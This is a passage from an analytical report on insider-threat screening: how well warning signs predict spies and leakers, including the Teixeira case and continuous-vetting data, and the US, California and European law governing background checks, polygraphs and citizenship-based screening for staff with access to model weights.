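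Rescreening could catch a new foreign tie, but it often depends on the employee to disclose it. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer who worked as a defense contractor, met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011 and later gave her classified information. His Top Secret clearance required him to report the relationship, but he disguised her identity on the forms. They met late in his career, so a check at the start of it could not have found her.

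## Do warning signs appear in time to act on them?

Requirement 3.9.2e depends on damaging information about an employee surfacing before they have done most of the harm and reaching someone who can close their accounts. Studies of past insiders suggest that the information usually exists, but it often surfaces only after the harm has begun, and it often reaches only a supervisor.

### Studies of known insiders

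In 2004, the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity center at Carnegie Mellon University, began publishing studies of real insider cases. In *Insider Threat Study*, Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2005) examined 23 incidents at financial organizations between 1996 and 2002. They chose the cases from public reports and Secret Service fraud investigations, then traced what each insider had done and said up to the incident. The attackers did not fit a common profile, according to Route Fifty's *Secret Service and CERT analyze insider threats* (2004).

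Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article in the CIA's journal, quote two results about timing from a set of 23 incidents. In 37% of the cases, the planning was noticeable, mostly from the insider's online activity. In 31%, someone else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. Those people were mostly coworkers, but some were friends or relatives, who have little reason to call the employer. Each percentage represents fewer than ten cases.

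A later study by the same partners found that, on average, employees who defrauded financial firms had been in the job for more than five years before they began the fraud, and their employers took nearly three years to detect it (Software Engineering Institute, *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector*, 2012). Most of these people would have passed a check at hiring, and whatever signs they gave afterwards did not lead to quick action.

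### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers describe a "critical path" that many insiders follow, roughly in this order:

- **Predispositions** that the person brings to the job, such as a drinking problem, earlier rule-breaking, or ties to people with opposing interests.
- **Stressors**, such as a divorce, a debt or a bad performance review.
- **Concerning behavior** that other people can see, such as quarrels, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
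- **A poor response** by the organization, which may ignore the behavior, investigate it badly or dismiss the person abruptly.

Many people have some of these factors, but few have all of them. Shaw and Sellers say a good response can take someone off the path. In one analysis they cite, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before contacting a foreign government, and 92% had one before handing over protected information. In 80% of cases, the employer had already noticed concerning behavior. In another study, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had problems with alcohol.

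The percentages come from an unpublished 2010 analysis of a case database, so outsiders can't easily check how the analyst counted. They also don't show how much time passed between the warning sign and the harm. A bad review gives the company plenty of time to act if it comes three years before an employee contacts a foreign service, but almost none if it comes a week before.

### Why the signs look stronger in hindsight

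The main problem with these studies is that they selected people already known to have done harm. Shaw and Sellers give no figures for honest employees, many of whom also arrive late, argue with colleagues or get a bad review.

Suppose one employee in 1,000 is an insider, and 80% of insiders have drawn attention for concerning behavior. If 5% of honest employees have too, an employee who has drawn such attention has about a 1.6% chance of being an insider. If 40% of honest employees have, the chance is about 0.2%. The published figure of 80% is the same in both cases, but the warning sign is eight times more informative in the first.

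Two other biases make the signs look more predictive than they are. Investigators search a convicted spy's past much more thoroughly than anyone searches an honest colleague's, so they find more. And insiders who left no visible signs are harder to catch, so fewer of them appear in the studies.

Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act. They suggest scoring people who have already come to the attention of security staff, to decide whom to investigate first. This is more modest than scoring a whole workforce, and it suits the evidence better.

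They also suggest that intelligence officers could use the same score to judge whether a foreign official is open to recruitment. Other countries' services can presumably do the same, so a recruiter may take an interest in an employee in visible trouble before the company's security office learns of the trouble.

### What continuous vetting has found

Continuous vetting, the government's automated record checks on cleared people, tests whether warning signs appear in time in a much larger, mostly honest group. In one early case, the system found an arrest warrant for attempted murder against an employee whose next scheduled review was five and a half years away, according to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021).

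In slides for contractors, DCSA (2021) reported 44,000 valid alerts, mostly about crime and money. Of these, 19,000 called for action, and 43% of those were new to DCSA. So fewer than one valid alert in five was both new and worth acting on. The slides leave out alerts that analysts had already rejected, so they don't show what share of all alerts were valid.

More recently, the Performance Accountability Council reported about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people per quarter. At that rate, a company with 2,000 staff would get about 90 a year. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (Jones, 2026) points out that an actionable alert is new information that needs review, not a finding against anyone. The council's reports do not give the number of alerts that exposed a spy.

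#### Earlier than what?

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems about three years earlier for high-risk positions, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones, than the old periodic reviews would have. Because those reviews were so infrequent, the figures overstate the benefit to a company worried about theft. If an arrest happens at a random point in a ten-year review cycle, the next review is five years away on average, so any system that noticed the arrest promptly would find it about five years earlier.

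The estimate also doesn't show that an alert came before the harm. The employee with the warrant had allegedly already tried to kill someone. A crime is recorded only after it happens, but the record may still come before another crime. Aaron Alexis, a contractor who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had arrests in police files that neither his employer nor the clearance authorities had seen. Shaw and Sellers think knowing about the arrests would probably have prevented the attack. A system that reports arrests automatically could help in such a case.

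Checking police and credit records is less likely to help with a recruited insider, whose records may both look clean. DCSA's 2021 chart of reasons for denying or revoking contractors' clearances lists finances, criminal conduct, personal conduct, drugs and alcohol, but not foreign influence.

#### How reliable are the figures?

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that the number of alerts that need review grew from about 30,000 a quarter in 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones measured the bars on the council's unlabeled chart and estimated that actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 that summer, then fell to about 50,000 by the end of the year. The council did not explain the drop. Alert counts are a poor guide to the level of risk because they can halve without any known change in people's behavior.

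GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) is the most useful audit, though it checked the government's statistics and not the quality of the alerts. GAO compared 305 statistics from seven agencies with the underlying case files where it could, and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete. None of the six statistics it examined on the average time to resolve an alert was both complete and accurate.

Agencies must also report how long they take to remove someone's access after a validated alert that suggests an imminent threat. Six of the seven agencies had incomplete data, and DCSA reported no figure because its systems do not record it. For 3.9.2e, the removal time is probably the program's most important number, since an early alert does little good if the person keeps their access for another month.

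Other evaluations are limited. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, a news story reposted by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians, reports that most of the 45 agencies GAO surveyed said continuous vetting had reduced risk, saved money, made them more efficient or brought other benefits. An agency could have agreed because of the savings alone. Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting clearance process still plagued by problems* reports that Congress ended a requirement for inspectors general to assess how effective and fair their agencies' enhanced security programs were.

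### What Jack Teixeira's unit knew

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and had a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified information to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform, and pleaded guilty in 2024. He acted on his own initiative, and no foreign service recruited him. But the Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691)* (2023) describes in unusual detail what his colleagues noticed and what they did about it.

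| Date | What people in the unit saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites | Told his supervisor, but put nothing in writing |
| September 15, 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note without checking what it said, ordered him to stop, and wrote a memo |
| October 25, 2022 | Teixeira asking very detailed questions at a briefing, and citing information he had no need to know | Ordered him to stop again, and wrote another memo |
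| January 30, 2023 | Teixeira viewing intelligence once more | Wrote a third memo, and gave security officials a much milder account without the memos |

The FBI believes that Teixeira began posting as early as February 2022, at first by retyping text. He began posting photographs of documents around January 2023, and the FBI arrested him on April 13. His colleagues first noticed a warning sign about five months after the leaks began. Cutting off his access in the summer of 2022 would not have prevented the earlier leaks, but it could have prevented most of the later ones, including the photographs.

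The Air Force Inspector General found that three people in his chain of supervision knew they had to report this information and intentionally did not. If any of them had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted his access, and the leaks might have ended several months sooner. According to CBS News, the investigation found that his supervisors didn't know he was posting classified material. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

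#### Why they kept it in the unit

Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". Others, confused by inconsistent rules, thought that telling a supervisor was enough. Many believed that anyone with a Top Secret clearance could read whatever was on the network, although Teixeira needed access only to maintain the computers. The unit had made this limit less clear by encouraging technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered.

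The discipline process made things worse. Because Teixeira was on federal orders, his unit had to coordinate any formal punishment with a squadron in Maryland. The inspector general heard that supervisors might avoid the resulting delay by writing informal memos, which left some airmen with many memos and no proper review.

Teixeira's background check had also turned up some negative facts earlier, but the government granted his clearance without telling his unit the details. The inspector general thought the unit might have acted faster if it had known. The Air Force had an office to combine reports from security, human resources, police and other sources, but some reports were never sent to it.

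A company following 3.9.2e could fail in the same way. By September 2022, a supervisor knew that Teixeira had broken a security rule, so adverse information had arguably "developed" under 3.9.2e. But the requirement does not oblige the supervisor to tell anyone. Continuous vetting would not have caught these incidents either, because none of them involved a court, a bank or the police.

### Software that watches staff

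Software that logs which pages each user opens could have flagged a network technician who kept reading intelligence reports, even if no colleague was willing to report him. Many companies can buy tools that compare each person's activity with their usual pattern or with the activity of people in similar jobs.

There is little public evidence on how well such tools work in real workplaces, and trustworthy false-alarm rates are especially hard to find. Researchers often test the tools on synthetic data, in which programmers generate the activity of imaginary employees and add a few insiders. A tool can score well on this data by finding only the patterns the programmers added. Real employees change projects, cover for sick colleagues and work odd hours before a deadline, all of which can look suspicious.

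The continuous vetting figures are the closest large-scale field results, but they come from checks of outside records, not from watching people work. The council's 2026 reports give the number of alerts but not the false-alarm rate. ClearanceJobs has asked for basic facts such as how many alerts the system generates and how quickly the government resolves them.

A company can fill part of this gap itself. Before relying on a tool, it could run the tool on last year's logs and count how many people it flags each week. Managers who know the projects could then review a sample of the flags. The company could also ask a trusted employee to imitate a thief, for example by slowly copying files from another team's project, and see whether the tool flags it. These tests would show how much work the false alarms create and whether the tool catches an obvious case, but not how well it performs against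 a professional.

Narrow rules are easier to test than general scores. A rule that flags anyone who opens valve drawings outside their assigned projects would have caught the engineer in the earlier example, who opened eleven of them, along with some honest colleagues who were helping each other. A manager could resolve most of those flags with a short conversation, but would have much less to ask about with a general "risk score" of 73.

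### Can monitoring create the problem it looks for?

Employees who feel watched and distrusted may come to resent their employer, and disgruntlement was the main motive for a minority of the spies in Herbig's study. In their 2004 report, the Secret Service and CERT warned that it would be "counterproductive to create an environment of mistrust", according to Route Fifty, and advised employers to explain that preventing attacks also benefits staff. The advice is sensible but did not come from an experiment.

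Shaw and Sellers offer more specific evidence, though it concerns harsh treatment rather than monitoring. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and said afterwards that his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. Shaw and Sellers also cite a study in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems.

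That figure doesn't prove that dismissal causes sabotage. Companies often dismiss people who are already angry or breaking rules, and some of them might have done damage anyway. The hacker's explanation was also convenient for him. But he could still do harm after leaving, as could Edward Lee Howard, the CIA trainee who took what he knew to the KGB after he was abruptly dismissed.

#### Does supportive handling work?

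Shaw and Sellers reply that a thoughtful response can lower the risk, for example by easing a stressor before the employee acts on it. This is hard to test with studies of offenders, because they leave out any cases where supportive management worked. An employee who was close to selling secrets but changed their mind after getting help with a debt would never appear in a database of insider cases. Studying only offenders also exaggerates the value of warning signs.

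The better argument for supportive handling is that it may bring in more reports. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet partly because they expected an overreaction. Shaw and Sellers found that coworkers hold back because they fear ruining someone's career, fear retaliation, or think that management favors the person. People would plausibly hold back less if a report usually led to a calm conversation, but neither the Air Force investigation nor the critical-path research measured whether gentler handling produces more reports.

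Treating an employee kindly is not enough if their access stays the same. Teixeira's supervisors were fairly lenient, and he kept reading intelligence after being told to stop. A company can avoid this by deciding on access separately from punishment. It could pause an engineer's access to the most sensitive files on the day someone reports a concern, keep paying the engineer, and make clear that it does this in every such case. The nuclear industry already withdraws access while it investigates a concern. An innocent engineer would still find this unpleasant, but a routine pause is less humiliating than an accusation and easier to reverse than a dismissal.

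### Where the process breaks down

For a warning sign to protect anything, someone has to notice it, report it to a person with authority, judge it correctly and limit access. The cases below failed at different steps. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave a huge collection of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010.

| Insider | Noticing | Reporting | Judging | Limiting access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
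| Aldrich Ames | Colleagues in Rome talked about his spending | A security officer told the senior CIA officer there, but nobody put it in his file | People believed his story about his wife's rich family | The spending did not lead to any limits |
| Edward Lee Howard | He made damaging admissions in a polygraph | The results reached the CIA officials who decided on his future | The CIA decided he was unfit | The CIA dismissed him, but he remembered its sources |
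| Chelsea Manning | Supervisors saw a violent outburst and other trouble | A supervisor recommended a discharge | The Army ignored the recommendation and sent her abroad, but later demoted her and planned a discharge | The Army took her weapon but left her access to classified files |
| Jack Teixeira | Colleagues saw four incidents | Security officials got only a mild version, in January 2023 | Supervisors treated the incidents as a matter for memos | He kept his access after all four |

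Someone noticed a warning sign in all four cases, but we know this partly because investigators studied them so closely. Cases in which a prompt report ended the matter rarely become famous, so the table can't show how often each step fails in general.

Noticing warning signs seems to be the least neglected step. Companies that spend heavily on better detection may get little from it if reports still stop with a supervisor, or if nobody has the authority to act on them. Reporting and limiting access are also the cheapest steps to improve. A company can name one person to receive concerns, tell everyone who that is, and decide in advance which accounts that person can suspend without asking a manager.

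Problems with judging warning signs are harder to fix, because an inheritance and a bribe can look the same from outside. Temporarily limiting someone's access helps too, since the company can protect its files before deciding whether the person is guilty.

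## May a company run background checks on its staff and repeat them?

A private employer in the United States may run background checks on its staff and repeat them during employment, even if it suspects no one. Federal and state laws mostly govern how the employer gets the information and what it does afterwards. California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, has some of the strictest rules.

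### Notice and consent

The main federal law on employee background checks is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers criminal records and job histories as well as credit. It applies when an employer gets a report from an outside business that compiles such information. According to FindLaw, it does not apply when an employer interviews its own employees or looks someone up on a public website. A security manager who searches court records online therefore has no FCRA duties, but paying a screening firm to search the same records creates several.

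The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires an employer to tell a person in writing that it may get a report on them, and to get their written authorization, before it obtains the report. The notice must be in "a document that consists solely of the disclosure". The employer must also certify to the screening firm that it has taken these steps and will not use the report to discriminate.

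Courts take the word "solely" literally. In *Syed v. M-I* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that an employer willfully broke the law by putting a release from liability in the notice. In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), the same court rejected a form that combined the federal notice with notices under state laws. A worker who proves a willful violation can recover $100 to $1,000 without showing any loss, which can be expensive for an employer that gave thousands of people the same bad form.

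A screening firm may also interview people about someone's character and way of life, which is the closest private equivalent of a security clearance interview. In that case, the employer must give the person another written notice and, if the person asks, describe the scope of the inquiry.

### One consent for later checks

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the FCRA, says one authorization can cover reports throughout a person's employment if the form says so clearly and conspicuously. Mondaq, a legal news site, also reports that an employer can get this permission at hiring and doesn't need a new one for each report. A company that wants to rescreen staff every two years therefore needs one properly worded form.

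Staff who signed a form that covered only hiring would need to sign a new one. MTAS's *Fair Credit Act*, a question-and-answer page from a University of Tennessee service for local governments, describes an employer that wants to check long-term employees before a promotion. The employer must notify those employees and get their written permission before it can obtain the reports.

An employee may refuse a background check, but in *Kelchner v. Sycamore Manor Health Center* (2004), a federal court in Pennsylvania held that the FCRA did not stop an employer from dismissing a worker who refused to sign a blanket authorization. The act doesn't address what happens if someone signs and later withdraws consent.

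### Before and after a decision

Before acting against someone because of a report, an employer must give them a copy of it and a summary of their rights. After acting, it must send a second notice that names the screening firm and explains how to dispute the report. The person can request another free copy within 60 days. The FCRA sets no waiting period between the notices, but many employers wait five business days.

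The first notice lets people point out mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name. This also helps the employer, because most people a check flags as possible spies will be innocent.

The notice requirement makes it harder for a company to follow 3.9.2e and protect its files immediately. The FCRA counts any employment decision that harms a current employee as an adverse action, so the company may have to give the first notice before it closes an engineer's accounts because of a report. A guilty engineer would then have time to copy files or destroy evidence. It is less clear whether briefly suspending an engineer's access on full pay counts as harm.

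Congress made an exception to the notice requirement only for the government. The head of a federal agency can delay the notice if, for example, it would endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or compromise classified information. The exception covers investigations into whether someone is eligible for access to classified information, or into the loss of that information. A private company cannot use it to protect CUI or model weights.

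### Investigations of suspected misconduct

JD Supra's *Background Screening* quotes section 603(y) of the FCRA, which exempts communications made in an investigation into suspected misconduct at work or into compliance with the law or the employer's "preexisting written policies".

The valve company could therefore hire outside investigators to look into the engineer's foreign payments without telling the engineer or asking permission. The investigators could report only to the company, its agents, and the authorities. The exception doesn't cover investigations of the engineer's creditworthiness, so the company would still need consent for a credit report.

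If the company then disciplined the engineer because of the findings, it would have to give the engineer a summary of the findings' "nature and substance". Littler's *FACT and How It Affects FCRA and Employment Investigations* explains that the company may leave out its sources, such as colleagues who gave information.

A company that relied on the section 603(y) exception to avoid a one-page form for routine checks would be taking a legal risk. It could require all staff to keep a clean record, then call each yearly check an investigation into compliance with that policy, and the exception's wording gives this some support. But FTC staff regard the exception as a narrow correction to help employers investigate misconduct, and think it covers only current employees, not applicants, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Closes Investigation Against Health Care Provider*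 (2015). Their view doesn't bind courts.

### Criminal records and federal discrimination law

No general federal law stops a private employer from asking about convictions. The FCRA lets screening firms report convictions of any age. They generally must omit arrests that are more than seven years old and did not lead to a conviction, but this limit doesn't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which include most engineering jobs.

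The main federal limit is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An employer may not reject a Black applicant for a conviction it would excuse in a white applicant. Title VII also covers disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule excludes more people from one group and the employer can't justify the rule as job-related and necessary. Conviction rates differ by race, so a ban on everyone with a record can have a disparate impact.

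In its 2012 guidance, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, advised employers to consider how serious a crime was, how long ago it happened, and what the job involves. Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rule. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that an internal EEOC memo gave staff until the end of September 2025 to close all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions.

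In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The opinion listed criminal background checks among the tools employers can use if they are reasonable or useful, or serve a valid business purpose. On October 28, the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. The vote was 2–1, according to HR Dive's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

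Workers can still sue employers for disparate impact despite these changes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Justice Department's opinion does not amend the statute or bind courts, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Workers whose charges the commission closed had 90 days to sue after receiving a letter. Claims under state law also survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

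### California's Fair Chance Act

California's Fair Chance Act generally bars private employers with five or more employees from asking about criminal history before making a conditional job offer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 809* lists records that these employers may never consider: arrests that did not lead to a conviction (with one exception), diversion programs, and convictions that a court has sealed, dismissed or expunged.

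If the check finds a conviction that the employer may consider, the employer must assess the person individually. The factors in the California Legislature's *AB 1008* (2017), the bill that created the act, are much like those in the withdrawn federal guidance. The employer can reject someone only if the conviction has a "direct and adverse relationship" with the specific duties of the job. Before making a final decision, it must send a written notice that identifies the conviction and includes any report, then wait at least five business days for a reply. If the person disputes the record and is gathering evidence, they get five more business days. A final rejection must also be in writing.

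The law also applies to rescreening. The California Civil Rights Department, which enforces it, says it covers employees "otherwise undergoing a background check." According to LCW's *California Modifies Regulation for Considering Criminal History in Employment Decisions*, the state's revised regulation, in force since October 2023, also bans using conviction history in ways that have an unjustified adverse impact on a protected group. An AI developer in California therefore still has to follow much the same rule that the federal government has stopped enforcing.

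Suppose a developer rescreens an administrator who can copy model weights and finds a new conviction for selling a former employer's customer data. That conviction is obviously related to the job. The developer would struggle to show that a drunk driving conviction was related, although a clearance adjudicator might count it against the administrator.

The ban on arrest records matters more for continuous checks than for one-time checks. A California company that bought a private alert service similar to the government's Rap Back would get many arrest notices it couldn't use. It may still ask an employee about an arrest while the employee is awaiting trial.

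### San Francisco and the investigative-report law

San Francisco's Fair Chance Ordinance adds limits on background checks for people who work in the city. Employers generally can't consider convictions more than seven years old, counted from sentencing, and must give people seven days to respond before acting on a record. A company with offices in San Francisco and Palo Alto might therefore have to treat the same conviction differently in each office.

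California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports on a person's character and reputation, which in practice include most background checks. The employer must give a separate notice that names the screening firm and describes the nature and scope of the investigation, and must let the person request a copy of the report. Because the notice must be this specific, a blanket consent that satisfies the FCRA may not be enough in California, and a cautious employer would send a new notice before each round of rescreening. An employer that changes screening firms would need to send a new one.

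Under this act, a screening firm generally can't report a conviction more than seven years old, whatever the job pays. Individuals who sue can recover their losses or $10,000, whichever is more. The act also requires employers that search public records themselves to give the person what they found within seven days, unless the person has waived that right. An employer investigating suspected misconduct can wait until the investigation ends.

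These rules probably do little to weaken a company's defenses against foreign intelligence services, because spies often have clean criminal records, as Aldrich Ames did when the CIA first checked him.

### Credit reports

California bars employers from using credit reports except for certain jobs. The exceptions include managers, people who can transfer the company's money, and people with access to trade secrets. A trade secret is confidential information that is valuable because others don't have it and that the company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Model weights that a developer keeps private should qualify, so it could check the credit of engineers and administrators who can access them, but not of a receptionist or an engineer who works only on the public website.

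The employer must tell the person which exception it is relying on. Restricting access to the weights protects the files and also strengthens the employer's legal case for credit checks. If the whole company can access the server that holds the weights, a court could doubt that the employer made reasonable efforts to keep them secret.

Federal bankruptcy law also prohibits private employers from dismissing someone solely because they have been bankrupt, so a company that dismissed people for their debts would be taking a legal risk.

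### Medical and psychological questions

The Americans with Disabilities Act sets different rules for three stages of employment:

- Before making a job offer, an employer can't ask about disabilities or require a medical examination.
- After a conditional offer, it can require an examination if it does so for everyone entering the same kind of job.
- Once someone is working, it can ask medical questions only if they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. This generally means having objective evidence that a medical condition is affecting the person's work or making them dangerous.

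Psychological tests can count as medical examinations. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a test designed partly to reveal mental illness was a medical examination, even though the employer used it to measure personality traits. A test of honesty or work habits may not count as one. An AI developer would find it very hard to copy the nuclear industry's repeated psychological assessments, because no regulation requires AI developers to conduct them.

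NIST's account of screening lists six qualities, including stability, which an employer could easily turn into questions about depression or therapy. Asking about conduct, such as missed deadlines or threats to colleagues, would be safer. Under the FCRA, screening firms can include medical information in their reports only if it is relevant to the job and the person has specifically consented in writing, although they can list medical debts in a form that hides the treatment.

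### Polygraphs

Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not require, request or suggest a lie-detector test. The ban covers voice-stress analyzers and similar devices. Employers also can't ask about the results of earlier tests, so an AI developer that hired a former CIA officer couldn't ask how the officer's last polygraph went.

An exception covers ongoing investigations into a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employer can request a polygraph, but no other kind of lie-detector test, and only from an employee who had access to the missing property and whom it reasonably suspects. It must explain the loss and its reasons for suspicion in writing, and give at least 48 hours' notice. The employee can refuse, and the employer can't discipline someone for refusing or failing unless it has other evidence.

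Suppose logs show that someone copied model weights to an unknown server, and twelve people had access. The developer couldn't ask all twelve to take a polygraph test, because access alone doesn't justify suspicion. If it found that one of them had disabled the logging that night, it could ask that person to take one. California law also prohibits employers from demanding a test, and requires them to tell the person about this protection in writing before giving a voluntary one.

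The exemptions for national security work let the federal government test some contractors' staff for intelligence or counterintelligence purposes, including people who work for the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and the FBI. They don't let private employers give the test themselves.

### What a government contract changes

The Fair Chance Act has an exception for jobs where the law requires a criminal background check. A nuclear plant clearly qualifies, because a federal regulation requires the check. A contractor whose agreement includes 3.9.1e has a weaker claim to the exception, because NIST's requirements are not laws and 3.9.1e does not specify a criminal check. An agency could reduce the doubt by naming the check and citing a regulation that requires it. California's credit-report law has a similar exception, which raises the same problem.

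A federal contract can also add restrictions. The Fair Chance to Compete for Jobs Act of 2019 bars contractors from asking about criminal history before a conditional offer if the person would work on the contract. It exempts checks the law requires and jobs with access to classified information.

Some state rules have exceptions for jobs where the government does the vetting. For example, California generally bars employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use, but not for jobs that require a federal background investigation or a security clearance.

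Adding 3.9.1e to an agreement doesn't exempt the contractor from the FCRA when it orders its own background reports, or from the limits on medical questions and polygraphs.

### Britain and the European Union

European data protection law is stricter about criminal records than US law. Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a company can generally hold data on convictions only if EU or national law authorizes it. An employee's consent is rarely enough, because European regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. The single consent form that permits years of rescreening in the United States would therefore usually not authorize it in the EU.

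National rules vary. In the Netherlands, a government office compares a person's record with the job and issues a certificate of conduct if it finds no objection. The employer sees the certificate but not the record.

Britain kept a version of the EU rules after leaving the EU. An employer in England or Wales can ask for a basic certificate, which shows only "unspent" convictions, those the law does not yet let people treat as closed. More detailed certificates are for specific kinds of work, such as work with children, and generally not for software engineering. It is also a crime for an employer to make someone request their own police file and hand it over.

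British companies, like American ones, can't buy national security vetting for their staff. They need a government sponsor or a contract that requires the vetting. EU governments also control access to their own vetting. A developer with staff in San Francisco, London and Amsterdam could use the same access rules in all three offices, but would need a separate screening policy for each country.

### Which checks can a California employer use?

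The table covers a California employer with no government contract. Federal notice and consent rules apply whenever it uses a screening firm.

| Check | Status | Main conditions | Repeating it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Generally allowed | Federal law requires an identity check at hiring, and the employee chooses which accepted documents to show | Allowed, for example by comparing a remote worker with the person the company hired |
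| Employment history | Generally allowed | The employer can't ask about past pay | Allowed, though it reveals little about current staff |
| Criminal record | Conditional | Only after a conditional offer, with limits on which records count, an individual assessment and written notices | Allowed, with a new assessment of anything the check finds |
| Credit | Conditional | Only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets | Allowed while the person holds such a job |
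| Foreign travel | Conditional | The employer can ask, but can't see border records and must avoid discrimination by national origin | Allowed, preferably through a reporting rule for everyone in the same role |
| Polygraph | Barred for screening | The employer can request one only from a reasonably suspected employee after a specific loss | Barred as a routine check |

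## May a company screen staff by citizenship or foreign ties?

A private US employer may ask its staff about foreign payments, foreign government posts and similar ties. It generally may not hire only US citizens unless a law, a regulation or a government contract requires it, and it may not reject people because of the country they come from.

| Fact | Example | Position of an employer with no government contract |
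| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizenship | An engineer is a citizen of India | Can't reject certain noncitizens, such as refugees, for not being citizens |
| Immigration status | The engineer has a green card, or a temporary work visa | The same law applies, but it does not protect temporary visa holders from this kind of discrimination |
| National origin | The engineer is a US citizen who was born in Tehran | Can't count it |
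| A particular tie | The engineer gets a stipend from a foreign ministry, or has a brother who is a foreign diplomat | Can ask about it, if it asks everyone in the same role |

Suppose one engineer was born in Shanghai, became a US citizen, and has no dealings with the Chinese government. Another was born in Ohio and gets a monthly stipend from a foreign defense ministry's research institute. A citizens-only rule would admit both, and a rule against people born in China would wrongly exclude the first and admit the second. To find out about the stipend, the company would have to ask about foreign ties.

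### The ban on citizenship discrimination

*Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (8 U.S.C. § 1324b) bars employers with more than three employees from rejecting or dismissing a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. Protected individuals are mainly US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and permanent residents. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

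Engineers on temporary visas, such as the H-1B for skilled workers, are not on the list. A company that refused all of them would not violate this part of section 1324b, but it would still take a legal risk, because some federal courts have read an older civil rights statute, 42 U.S.C. 1981, as barring private employers from discriminating against noncitizens.

The ban doesn't apply when a law, regulation, executive order, or federal, state or local government contract requires the discrimination. An employer may also prefer a citizen over a noncitizen if the two are equally qualified. That exception doesn't justify a rule that excludes noncitizens before the employer has compared applicants' qualifications.

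A judge can order an employer that breaks the law to hire the person it discriminated against, provide back pay, and pay a penalty. The statute sets the penalty for a first order at $250 to $2,000 per person, and the Justice Department raises these amounts for inflation. An AI developer could owe far more in back pay than in penalties.

Section 1324b covers hiring, recruiting and dismissal, but not promotion or assignments. A developer that employed a refugee but kept them off the team that handles model weights might therefore comply. If the job consisted of handling the weights, though, excluding the refugee from that work would be a refusal to hire.

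### The ban on national-origin discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars national-origin discrimination in hiring, pay and other conditions of employment, so it covers decisions about access to weights. It applies to most private employers with 15 or more employees, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. Section 1324b bans national-origin discrimination in hiring and firing by smaller employers.

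The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII does not ban citizenship discrimination as such. But the EEOC's rules treat a citizenship requirement as unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

Title VII's national security exception is narrower than the one in section 1324b. It applies only when the security requirement comes from a federal statute or an executive order, as the EEOC explained in a letter about a citizenship rule imposed by the State Department. A contract alone is not enough, and neither is a company's own judgment that someone from a certain country is a risk.

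These rules can push a company toward a broader policy than it wants. Its security team may be concerned about one country's intelligence service, but refusing to hire people from that country is national-origin discrimination. The Justice Department's *Protecting Your Right to Work* lists rejecting a qualified worker because of "the country the worker is from" as an example of potential discrimination. Refusing to hire anyone on a temporary visa is easier to defend, but it excludes many more people, most of them from countries the team has no concerns about.

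Federal enforcement has also shifted toward protecting American workers. The EEOC revised its web page on national origin to mention them and removed a section on citizenship discrimination, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination*. The change doesn't amend either statute.

### When would the NIST citizenship requirement be lawful?

The legal risk of the citizenship requirement in the draft of SP 800-172 Revision 3, 03.09.04E, depends on who fills in its blank.

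If an agency puts the requirement in a contract and specifies US citizens, the contractor can rely on the exception in section 1324b. If the agency leaves the choice to the contractor and the contractor writes in "US citizens", its claim to the exception is much weaker, because the contract required some citizenship rule but the contractor chose one that excludes refugees and permanent residents. A careful contractor would ask the agency to specify the citizenship rule in writing.

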